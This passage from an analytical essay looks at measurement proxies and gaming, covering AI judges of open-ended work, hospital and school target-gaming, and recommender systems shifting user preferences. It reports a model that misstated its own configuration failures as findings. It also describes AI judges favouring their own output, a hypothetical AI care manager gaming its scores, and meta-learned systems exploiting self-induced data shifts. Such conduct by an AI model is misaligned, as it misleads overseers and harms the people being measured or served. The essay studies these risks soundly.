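In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) develop this view from Scott's account of legibility. They use "thin description" for a standard measure that an institution applies to everyone, such as a hospital's average length of stay. A "thick description", a term they take from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, includes the context that gives an action its meaning.

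One example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the trades alone would make them look pointless. The anthropologist Malinowski showed that the objects were symbols of achievement and social standing.

Large institutions could not rely on thick descriptions because only trained people could write and interpret them. Kommers and colleagues want language models to do part of this work, which they call domain-agnostic qualitative coding. Social scientists already turn text into data by writing a "code", which defines what to look for and how to score it. A code might describe how enraged people use punctuation, and readers would use it to score each social media post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Normally an expert writes a new code for each study and trained assistants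 apply it. Under the proposal, a language model would write a code to suit the situation and apply it, and professional human coders would check its scores by scoring some of the same material themselves.

In the care home, a model might find that the notes often mention residents asking to go out, and create a code for how much residents decide about their own day. The owners may never have thought to measure that. Finding such omissions is the most attractive part of the proposal, because much of the harm from proxies falls on things nobody listed.

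*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper with no experiments, so nobody knows yet how accurate the method would be. The nearest evidence it cites is research in which language models distinguished dog whistles (coded political phrases) from innocent uses of the same words. That is a much narrower task than judging whether a home is a good place to live.

Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a system could claim to free an institution from standard categories while only making the categories harder to see, and that a state could use the same methods to search people's personal data for disloyal thoughts. Officials' limited view protected the Tanzanian farmers who smuggled or complied slowly, and an overseer that reads everything would remove that protection.

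### The scrutable state

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) applies a similar idea to government. Caputo, a law scholar, uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can understand regulators, which is roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility.

On this account, American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Agencies need expertise to govern complicated things, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. While the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical dispute about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

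Courts mostly dealt with this by checking procedure, such as whether an agency had kept a record and given reasons. Caputo calls these checks procedural proxies, and they have become burdensome. Changing one number, the national standard for fine particles in the air, recently took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble. Caputo lists defensive documentation among the burdens, so agencies have already adapted to the checks.

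The Supreme Court has recently tried to make government easier to understand by making it simpler. In June 2026, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which makes it clearer whom to blame. Caputo agrees that government has become too hard to follow but thinks the Court's remedy sacrifices expertise. AI could instead make agencies easier to understand while leaving them as complicated as their work requires. It could put technical material into plain terms, identify the assumptions behind a decision, and let a judge or a citizen ask questions about an enormous record.

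Caputo would also change the law. Agencies would record the purpose, tests, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in a decision in a dossier. If an update to the system amounted to changing a rule, the agency would have to go through a formal process. Courts, which once deferred to agencies for their expertise, would defer to those that had audited their AI tools to a set standard.

Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic version with current AI, given careful testing and legal safeguards, but considers it more speculative that AI could help courts check whether an agency's reasoning is right. That ranking seems correct, since finding the assumptions in a 200-page document is much easier than judging them. Deference to audits could also recreate the original problem, because an agency that wins in court whenever its audit is in order has a reason to organise its work around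 the audit.

AI has made writing easier as well as reading. If a company can produce thousands of detailed comments at almost no cost, an agency might need AI just to keep up with them.

### What AI still leaves out

Henry Farrell, who sided with Scott against DeLong, is much more doubtful about AI in government, but he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accept that something important has changed. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) says that large models have made "tractable" a body of cultural information that was previously too large and complex to work with at scale.

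But Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that a language model is itself a "coarse-graining", a representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. Census categories and the statistics that central bankers use are coarse-grainings too. On this view, an overseer who uses AI still sees a simplified world, though one simplified in a different way, and we should ask what information is lost and who benefits from its loss.

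Their historical example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it themselves, which helped honest people on both sides. But grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a more lucrative grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was rigged. Farrell and Shalizi think people may find it even harder to explain what AI is doing to them, because we might not have words for the details a model loses.

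The grain story partly supports this case. An AI inspector that could judge every wagonload might have got farmers a fairer price for grain near the top of its grade. But farmers would have had to trust the inspector, and a written definition of a grade is easier to dispute than a model's verdict.

Farrell and Shalizi's other objection is harder to answer. Bureaucracies frustrate people partly because they serve several goals that can't be measured on a common scale, so no design is best for all of them. Adding AI to a bureaucracy "will solve some problems but will worsen others" and create new ones. A model that reads every note in the care home might find that a resident badly wants to walk to the garden alone and will probably fall if she does. Reading more notes won't settle how much her freedom is worth against the risk of a fracture. Combining the two into a single mark for the home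 makes that choice for her, possibly without anyone noticing.

It also matters whom the AI works for. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, contrasts two kinds of reformer. The people behind DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration, thought officials should mainly carry out the wishes of those at the top. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to obvious needs and to revise their measures as they learn more. AI that reads free text could probably serve either group. It could bring a night nurse's complaint to the owners' attention, or help them catch her bending a rule when she had good reason to.

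Welfare offices already use AI to decide whom to help. *How algorithms shape who the state sees* (2026), from the London School of Economics, describes a case study of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty. SISFOH uses administrative data to classify households, and these classifications inform decisions about who is eligible for support. The researchers, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, argue that AI can change how a government defines a social problem, whom it considers deserving and how it justifies its decisions, as well as deliver existing policy faster. They don't conclude that governments should avoid AI, but they want these systems to stay open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge.

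Kommers and colleagues could fairly reply that classified administrative data is the kind of thin description they want to get away from. The Peruvian case is therefore weak evidence about a model that reads a family's own account of its life. But however rich that account is, the ministry still has to decide whether to pay the family, so it must eventually turn the description into a category.

### How well AI judges open-ended work

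An AI judge is only useful if it can tell good from bad where no quick test exists. The research group Epoch AI has studied something close to this, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the group's first round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of a checklist, based on what Epoch expects of its employees, that the work satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

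The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart with too much information.

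In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This should worry anyone who wants an AI overseer, because an AI judge that made the same kind of mistake in a care home might report that residents had stopped going outside, when the nurses had only switched to a different form.

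In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

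The tendency of models to rank their own work above something better is the most relevant result here, because it is a failure of judgement. Most of the other results show how well models do a job, and a person can be a good critic of novels without being able to write one. The finding comes from one organisation's tasks, though, so the bias might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Progress can be fast where success is easy to check. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six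 months.

AI is also getting better at open-ended work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models can complete substantially more real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept than earlier models could. Both groups still have people grade the work, which may mean they don't fully trust AI to do it, although benchmark makers would have other reasons to want human grades.

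The owners of the care home need a judge that is better than a count of falls, even if it is imperfect. Today's models could probably meet that standard by reading the notes and reporting that the lounge has gone quiet. Problems arise when the owners tie the manager's pay to the model's assessment.

### Pleasing a better judge

An AI system's judgment of the quality of care is still a proxy for good care, no matter how much the system has read. Kommers and colleagues expect every metric to fail as a proxy eventually, which is why they want verbal descriptions. But their method turns descriptions into scores, and even if it didn't, a manager whose pay depended on a favourable description would have a reason to get one in whatever way was easiest.

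Choosing the right words takes very little effort. Kommers and colleagues cite psychological research in which people rated the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them. Suppose an AI judge has a similar weakness, so that its mark out of 100 for a given week varies with the wording of the notes, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the manager drafts 100 versions, tries them on a copy of the judge and submits the one with the highest mark, it will gain about 10 points on average, even though the residents' week was the same in every version. Farrell and Shalizi warn of a similar problem in government, where a model's answer may depend on the exact wording of a question and officials with their own agendas can exploit that.

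The owners could check the notes against video, so the manager would have to change the home itself to get a better mark. At the invented prices used earlier, keeping residents in chairs costs £2,000 a year and physiotherapy costs £40,000. The new judge marks the home down for the chairs. For another £5,000, the manager could have staff wheel each resident into the garden for ten minutes a week and ask about their childhood. The notes would be true and would read well, but the residents would still spend nearly the whole week sitting down.

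A better judge would detect that too. Each improvement makes imitation more expensive, so better judges are worth having, but physiotherapy becomes the manager's cheapest option only when a convincing imitation costs more than £40,000. Until then, staff would increasingly organise the residents' days around producing text that the judge rates highly. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger. Drawing on the theorist Karen Barad, they note that making something legible can put pressure on it to fit the categories that make it legible.

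If AI judges also favour writing like their own, a care home where AI writes the notes could outscore one where nurses write them, even if it gives worse care. Managers would then have a reason to replace the nurses' notes with AI-written ones. A judge that can read free text is valuable because it can use details such as a nurse's remark that one resident eats only when the radio is on, and such remarks would probably be among the first things to disappear from the notes.

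## What hospitals, schools and training schemes did when they were measured

The care home is invented, but governments have judged real hospitals, schools and training centres by published figures for decades. Economists who studied how the staff reacted found the same three responses that were open to the care home's manager. Some services really improved, some staff falsified their records, and some services changed whom they served, or how, so that accurate figures looked better.

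### Shorter waits in England

Patients in the National Health Service (NHS) used to wait a long time for planned operations, in some cases over two years. In 2000 the government told hospitals in England that nobody should be waiting more than 18 months by March 2001, and it planned to cut the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, while successful ones got more freedom to run their hospitals. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* and compare it to the production targets of the Soviet Union.

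Scotland had the same health policy as England until 1999, when it gained control of its own. It did not adopt England's new regime, so researchers could compare the two countries. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured how the share of long waits changed in England and subtracted the change in Scotland, to remove the effect of anything that affected both countries equally. On this measure, the share of people on the list who had waited over six months fell by about 20%, and the share who had waited over a year fell by about 60%.

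Propper and colleagues found a similar effect in the records that hospitals make when they discharge patients, which neither government used to check the targets. This makes it less likely that English hospitals produced the results by doctoring their waiting lists. Health spending was also rising at the time. When the researchers allowed for spending or staffing, the estimated effect was smaller but didn't disappear.

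The same team then looked for anything that hospitals had sacrificed to meet the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that the average wait fell by 13 days compared with Scotland, and waits near the top of the range fell by 55 days. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, without taking fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. Death rates didn't rise, but they are a crude measure of care, since waiting too long for a new hip causes pain but seldom death.

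The team did find some tidying of the waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or couldn't attend, which stopped the clock on their wait, or remove them from the list. A hospital under heavy pressure from the targets admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure, but it also removed about 180 more and suspended about 70 more. Propper and colleagues suspect that the extra removals and suspensions either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect patients much overall, but they accept that their figures would not show whether someone was removed and never treated. Even if hospitals had wrongly dropped all 250 of those patients, the extra patients they treated would still outnumber them, so the improvement was mostly real.

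### False records

Scotland had its own guarantee that nobody would wait more than 12 months, and its published figures showed almost nobody waiting that long. But hospitals gave a special code to patients who had put off an appointment, needed highly specialised treatment or seemed to be of low clinical priority, and the figures left these patients out. In December 2002, about 109,000 people were waiting, and 28% of them had a code. Propper and colleagues conclude that Scotland would have missed its target under the English rules for counting. No manager's job depended on the Scottish target, so a record can evidently become misleading without severe penalties.

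Some English ambulance staff went further and changed the numbers. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only about 40%. Once it became a key part of each service's published rating, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. According to Bevan and Hood, the doctored records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded calls of eight to nine minutes as taking less than eight.

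Accident and emergency departments, which had to deal with patients within four hours, are a more mixed case. Officially, the share of patients who spent longer than that fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, an improvement of about 18 percentage points. When inspectors surveyed patients, the share reporting a visit of under four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, an improvement of 8 points. The periods don't match exactly and patients may misjudge how long they waited, but departments seem to have improved perhaps half as much as the official figures suggest. Even that smaller improvement may have mattered a great deal. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), a study of how doctors responded to England's emergency waiting-time policy, concluded that the policy saved lives.

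It is hard to say how common deliberate falsification was. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. But nobody audited the figures systematically, even though much of the data came from the trusts that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood point out that a suspicious reader could take the lack of systematic audits as a sign that ministers preferred not to look for falsification.

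Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, lists cheating scandals in Georgia, Nevada, Virginia and several other American states, where teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores after governments began to judge teachers by them. The list doesn't show what share of teachers cheated.

### True figures and worse care

One major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. In incident forms, staff linked these delays to 25 patients losing their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. Even accurate figures on waiting times for new patients would not have shown this harm.

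Bevan and Hood give other examples. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Critics alleged that some ambulance services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. If so, the services did reach more patients in time, but people in villages waited longer. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met this target by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. That is closer to a false record, although the patients were moved.

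Most of this evidence comes from inspections and anecdotes, so it is hard to know how much harm was done in total. The evidence on heart surgery is much better.

### Surgeons and healthier patients

From December 1990, New York State published the share of patients at each hospital who died after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. Pennsylvania began doing the same in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look incompetent. But a surgeon examining a patient can see more than a database records. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one is much sicker.

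Suppose a hospital has 900 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die after a bypass, and 100 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. If it operates on all of them, 19 people die and its death rate is 1.9%. If it turns away the 100 sickest, its death rate falls to 1%, but if 15% of them die without the operation, total deaths rise to 24. In this invented example, the hospital nearly halves its published death rate while five more people die.

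Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether something like this happened in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records on nearly all elderly Americans on Medicare who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994, and compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They included heart attack patients because hospitals have little say over who arrives in an emergency. They used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year as a rough measure of how ill the patient already was.

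| Patients | Average hospital costs in the previous year, 1990 | The same, 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere. Bypass patients became clearly healthier in the two states that published death rates, but not in the other states taken together. In neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass patients' earlier costs also fell, but only by 1.6%. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypasses, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon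 for severely ill patients.

The report cards seemed to work very well only when researchers limited the count to people who had the operation. Those patients' death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier researchers had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements in care, and Dranove and colleagues got a similar result when they counted the same way. When they counted everyone who had a heart attack, the sicker patients were worse off. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points in this group, from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks became more common. Deaths in the group rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Healthier patients had more bypasses but benefited only slightly, and the cost of care went up.

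There was also some real improvement, as sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the benefits might have grown later, for instance if weak surgeons improved or stopped operating.

Choosing patients is the closest human match to simplifying the environment. The surgeons changed who had the operation, but every recorded death was real, and an auditor checking the hospital's files would have found nothing wrong. Choosing patients also brings the same two gains as the chairs in the care home, because healthier patients die less often and their outcomes are easier to predict. The match is imperfect because keeping residents in chairs changes the residents themselves, while the surgeons only changed which patients counted.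 The researchers could see the damage because they also counted people who never had the operation.

Doctors have also sorted patients in response to money. In *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, Alexander (2017) studied a programme in which American hospitals paid doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating Medicare patients. The doctors became more likely to admit patients who could earn them a high bonus, and sorted patients by how healthy they were.

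### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools usually can't turn pupils away, but they can choose which ones to help. Under No Child Left Behind, a US law that took effect in 2002, each school's rating depended on how many of its pupils reached a set standard. A teacher gained nothing by helping a pupil who would pass anyway, and very little by helping one who was sure to fail.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied this in Chicago in a 2010 paper. They compared the scores of ten- and eleven-year-olds who took the test after the law came in with those of earlier pupils who had started at a similar level. They did the same for a similar reform the city introduced in 1996. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did no better, and the results for the strongest were mixed.

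Neal and Schanzenbach inferred from this that teachers had shifted their attention to pupils near the pass mark. They didn't watch the lessons, so the inference could be wrong, but it fits the incentive well and the pattern appeared after two separate reforms. This problem is milder than the one in heart surgery. The pupils in the middle presumably learned something and the weakest mostly missed out on gains, whereas the sickest heart patients got worse.

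Some schools came closer to choosing which pupils were tested. David Figlio studied cases in Florida where schools suspended two pupils over the same incident. The pupil with weaker test scores tended to get the longer suspension, and the gap widened around the time of the annual tests, when suspending a weaker pupil could keep a low score out of the school's average.

### Trainees who would have found work anyway

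Job training schemes seem especially prone to this kind of selection. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which governed American training for poor and unemployed people from 1983, the government judged local centres largely by how many trainees had jobs soon after leaving and what they earned. It didn't estimate how they would have done without the training. A centre could therefore score well by enrolling people who were about to find work anyway, which economists call cream-skimming.

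The economist James Heckman and several co-authors looked for cream-skimming and found less harm than one might expect. In a 1996 paper, Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber studied how one centre chose among its applicants. Its staff favoured people with poor job prospects, even though this hurt the centre's results, apparently because they cared more about helping the people who most needed it. One centre can't represent the whole country, but this one shows that staff don't always cream-skim when they have an incentive to.

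Heckman, Smith and Carolyn Heinrich reported in 2002 that centres did respond to the government's standards, but that cream-skimming made little difference to how much good the scheme did overall. They were more worried about the measure itself, because trainees' jobs and wages soon after the course were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively related, to how much the training helped them in the long run. A centre could meet the standards honestly, without turning anyone away, and still put its effort into the wrong courses.

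### When real improvement is more likely

The English waiting-time targets and the American report cards both put strong pressure on doctors and hospitals, but the targets had much better results. A short wait is itself something patients want, whereas a low death rate among people who had an operation is only a sign of good surgery. English hospitals could also meet their targets honestly, by doing more operations.

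Propper and colleagues suggest other reasons. Nearly everyone agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have worked harder because they believed in the target. The government also announced the limits years ahead and kept tightening them, which gave managers a reason to reorganise properly instead of looking for a quick fix. Funding also rose, which would have made reorganising easier. These are guesses about a single policy, but later work supports the last one. *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care*, by the King's Fund, an English health think tank, reports that successful efforts usually combined several measures, including a sufficient supply of care. In England in the 2000s, they mostly involved increasing supply and improving how the health system worked.

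Extra money for physiotherapy would have a similar effect at the care home's invented prices. If the owners paid £39,000 of the £40,000 bill, physiotherapy would cost the manager less than keeping residents in chairs.

Reviews of many incentive schemes are less encouraging than the results for English waiting lists. In a 2017 survey of research on paying doctors and hospitals for performance, Doran, Maurer and Ryan describe a review of 32 studies, which concluded that payments generally improved the tasks they targeted but found little evidence that patients' health improved. A broader summary of 22 reviews reached similar conclusions, with the caveat that the effects of the payments were hard to separate from those of other reforms at the time. A third review, of incentives for family doctors, found modest improvements in the rewarded activities but could include only seven studies. Doctors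 could have produced these results without cheating, by doing exactly what the scheme paid for, such as measuring blood pressure more often, without making much difference to patients' health.

Measured institutions often improve on what people measure, and some of the improvement is real. It is much less clear how often they falsify records or select easy cases instead, because researchers tend to study schemes where they already suspect a problem. Selecting easy cases seems most likely where staff can choose whom they serve and can predict who will do badly more accurately than anyone could from the database.

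### How staff differ from an AI manager

These studies are the best evidence we have on how organisations respond to being scored, but an AI manager might respond differently. Staff at the training centre Heckman studied passed over applicants who would have improved its results, because they wanted to help the others. Bevan and Hood describe how St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to its own bad results in heart and lung transplants and stopped performing them before the government withdrew its approval. People bring such values from their training and their lives outside work, but an AI manager would have only what its developers had managed to instil, which might be a great deal or very little.

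Professional values can also weaken. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who report their own failures, from "honest triers", who don't volunteer failures but don't hide them, and "reactive gamers", who share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance. They suspect that targets turn honest staff into gamers, as people notice that colleagues who play by the rules get worse ratings. They couldn't count the people in each group. If they are right, a scheme's early results will understate how much gaming there will be after ten years. Training an AI system on its score could cause a similar shift much faster.

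Human staff also have limited power to change the things being measured. A surgeon can turn away a patient but can't control who has a heart attack, and an ambulance manager who wants to move a depot has to find a site and persuade the crews. The hospitals also had to work out their tricks more or less separately, and many never did, whereas an AI manager running 500 care homes could copy a trick from one to the rest the same day. On this point, the human evidence probably understates what a capable AI system could do.

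The comparison with hospitals may overstate the problem in one respect. Hospital managers gamed their targets partly because they feared losing their jobs, and the government couldn't rewrite their motives. The owners of an AI manager can retrain it if they catch it gaming its targets, or test it beforehand in a simulated home, although it might behave differently in the real one.

Much of what we know about gaming in hospitals also comes from people who talked about it. Surgeons told researchers they were avoiding sick patients, and doctors told the British Medical Association that their hospitals were bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Staff at the eye hospital filled in the forms that recorded which patients had gone blind. In the care home, the nurses could still complain about the chairs, as long as their complaints didn't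 go to the AI manager.

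## Whether recommender systems make people easier to predict

Hospital managers and teachers mostly changed which people counted towards their figures, because changing the people themselves was much harder. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, may be better able to change people. Some users spend hours a day with one, and companies train these systems to raise figures such as clicks or viewing time. If a deployed AI system has already changed people to suit its objective, it is likely to be a recommender system.

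### Russell's claim and LeCun's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks recommender systems have made people easier to predict. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July, he argued that systems trained to maximise clicks or engagement learn to make users' choices more predictable by changing their behaviour over a long period. He also thought people with extreme views were probably more predictable, so these systems would polarise users despite having no political preference.

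A recommender might get more clicks by making a viewer's tastes more predictable. Suppose a viewer wants football on half of her evenings and cookery on the rest, and clicks only if the top video matches her mood. A recommender that can't tell her mood gets a click on 50% of evenings. If months of football videos lead her to want football nine evenings in ten, it gets a click on 90% of them, even though it still can't tell her mood.

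In July, Russell said that theory and simulations suggested recommender systems make people easier to predict, but that large-scale experiments to test this were impossible because social media companies were so secretive. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), written in December for a Senate forum on AI, drops this caution. It lists turning people into "more predictable consumers of content" among the risks of current systems that researchers had studied extensively, but gives no new evidence for the stronger wording.

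The best-known reply came in 2019, when Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, argued with Russell on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. It had also limited clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. Russell answered that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook would not have dropped those objectives if they had been right.

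Neither LeCun nor Russell offered evidence about whether users had become more predictable. LeCun's reply shows that a company can correct a bad objective, but not whether the old objective had changed users. Russell's answer shows that clicks were a bad target, but clickbait is enough to explain that, since people can click on a misleading headline without their tastes having changed.

Later in the thread, LeCun made the more relevant point that nearly all AI systems learn in advance and then carry out their task without regard to the objective, so they can't come up with new ways to pursue it. This resembles Byrnes's argument about training on fixed data and has the same weakness. If a company keeps retraining its recommender on what users do next, the training data reflects the recommender's past influence.

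### Three claims in one

Russell argues that recommendations change what people do, that they narrow the range of what people do, and that the system causes this narrowing because predictable users are worth more. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

A recommender could narrow someone's tastes by accident, much as Demski's prediction machine did with the person who kept consulting it. If a system built only to get a click tonight happens to keep recommending football, and the viewer gets used to it, she becomes as predictable as if the system had planned it. By Hardt and colleagues' definition, the system is steering her only if it narrows her tastes because doing so improves its score.

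Making users more predictable also does not necessarily help a system that maximises clicks, because a user who is certain never to click is perfectly predictable.

### A test for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems would take advantage of this kind of gain. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its incoming data. A news recommender can cause one by changing what its readers want, or by driving some away so that the rest are easier to predict. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted.

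They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. To find out what makes a system start responding to a hidden incentive, they built two very small problems, which they call unit tests after the checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in every round and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the learner doesn't influence them. But the learner can make A easier to predict by giving a prediction above 0.5 for B, which makes A exactly zero in the next round.

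Suppose A and B normally have a variance of 1 each. Honest predictions give an expected error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for B has an expected error of about 1.25 on B and none on A. Its total error is more than a third lower, even though it predicts B less accurately, because it has made A trivial to predict.

Ordinary learners almost never used the loophole. After each round they adjusted their predictions to reduce that round's error, and overshooting on B increased that error. The benefit came a round later, when the training no longer connected it with the prediction that caused it.

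Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, an outer layer of training that adjusts how the learners learn. Their main version, population-based training, runs many learners side by side. After a set number of rounds, it ranks them by their latest results, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as how fast each one learns.

In a large population, some learner will probably drift above 0.5 by chance. Its A goes quiet, it ranks near the top, and the outer layer copies it. Learners that use the loophole therefore spread, even though the score is the same as before and no individual learner has been trained to look ahead. This happened more in larger populations and when the outer layer stepped in more often.

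The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, but with population-based training it often cooperated.

Even without an outer layer, Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of this test, though its settings gave future rewards no weight. A learner that tends to repeat its last move will mostly cooperate just after it has cooperated. Those rounds bring high rewards, so it attributes the rewards to cooperation. Giving future rewards no weight evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will act short-sightedly.

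The proposed remedy, context swapping, puts several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy every round. If a learner makes its copy easy to predict, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The first learner no longer outranks its rivals, so the outer layer doesn't favour replicating it. In both tests, swapping cut the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, although small populations that were ranked very often still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

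Swapping AI systems helps only if the benefit of an action arrives after the swap. If the owners of several care homes rotated their AI managers every quarter, each manager would still gain from keeping residents in chairs, because that lowers the number of falls in the same quarter.

### Simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. In each round a reader arrives, the recommender chooses which topic to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Seeing a topic at the top always makes that type of reader more interested in it, and readers who dislike what they see come back less often. The experiment compared recommenders with and without population-based training in 20 trials.

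The recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it. They also changed readers' interests more and faster, and they changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader was left. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it. Stronger systems may therefore be more likely to find ways to gain accuracy by changing their readers. Context swapping, which had worked in the unit tests, was not effective here.

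The researchers stress that they built the shifts into the site themselves, so the experiment tests only whether meta-learning makes them larger. It may still be relevant to real platforms, because a company that tries several versions of its recommender on different users for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is running something like an outer layer by hand. It is unclear whether a month is long enough for changed tastes to decide which version wins.

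In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. They compared a recommender that maximised engagement over a long period with a short-sighted one that served current tastes. The long-term system made users' tastes converge on a single point. The short-sighted system did too, though less strongly, so convergence alone can't show that a system is optimising for the long term.

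To judge how bad these changes were, Carroll and colleagues compared them with what happened to simulated users given a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. These users' tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted the opposite way. The researchers then measured how much each recommender's engagement depended on tastes that users would not otherwise have had. On this measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a third system that they had penalised for shifting users' tastes.

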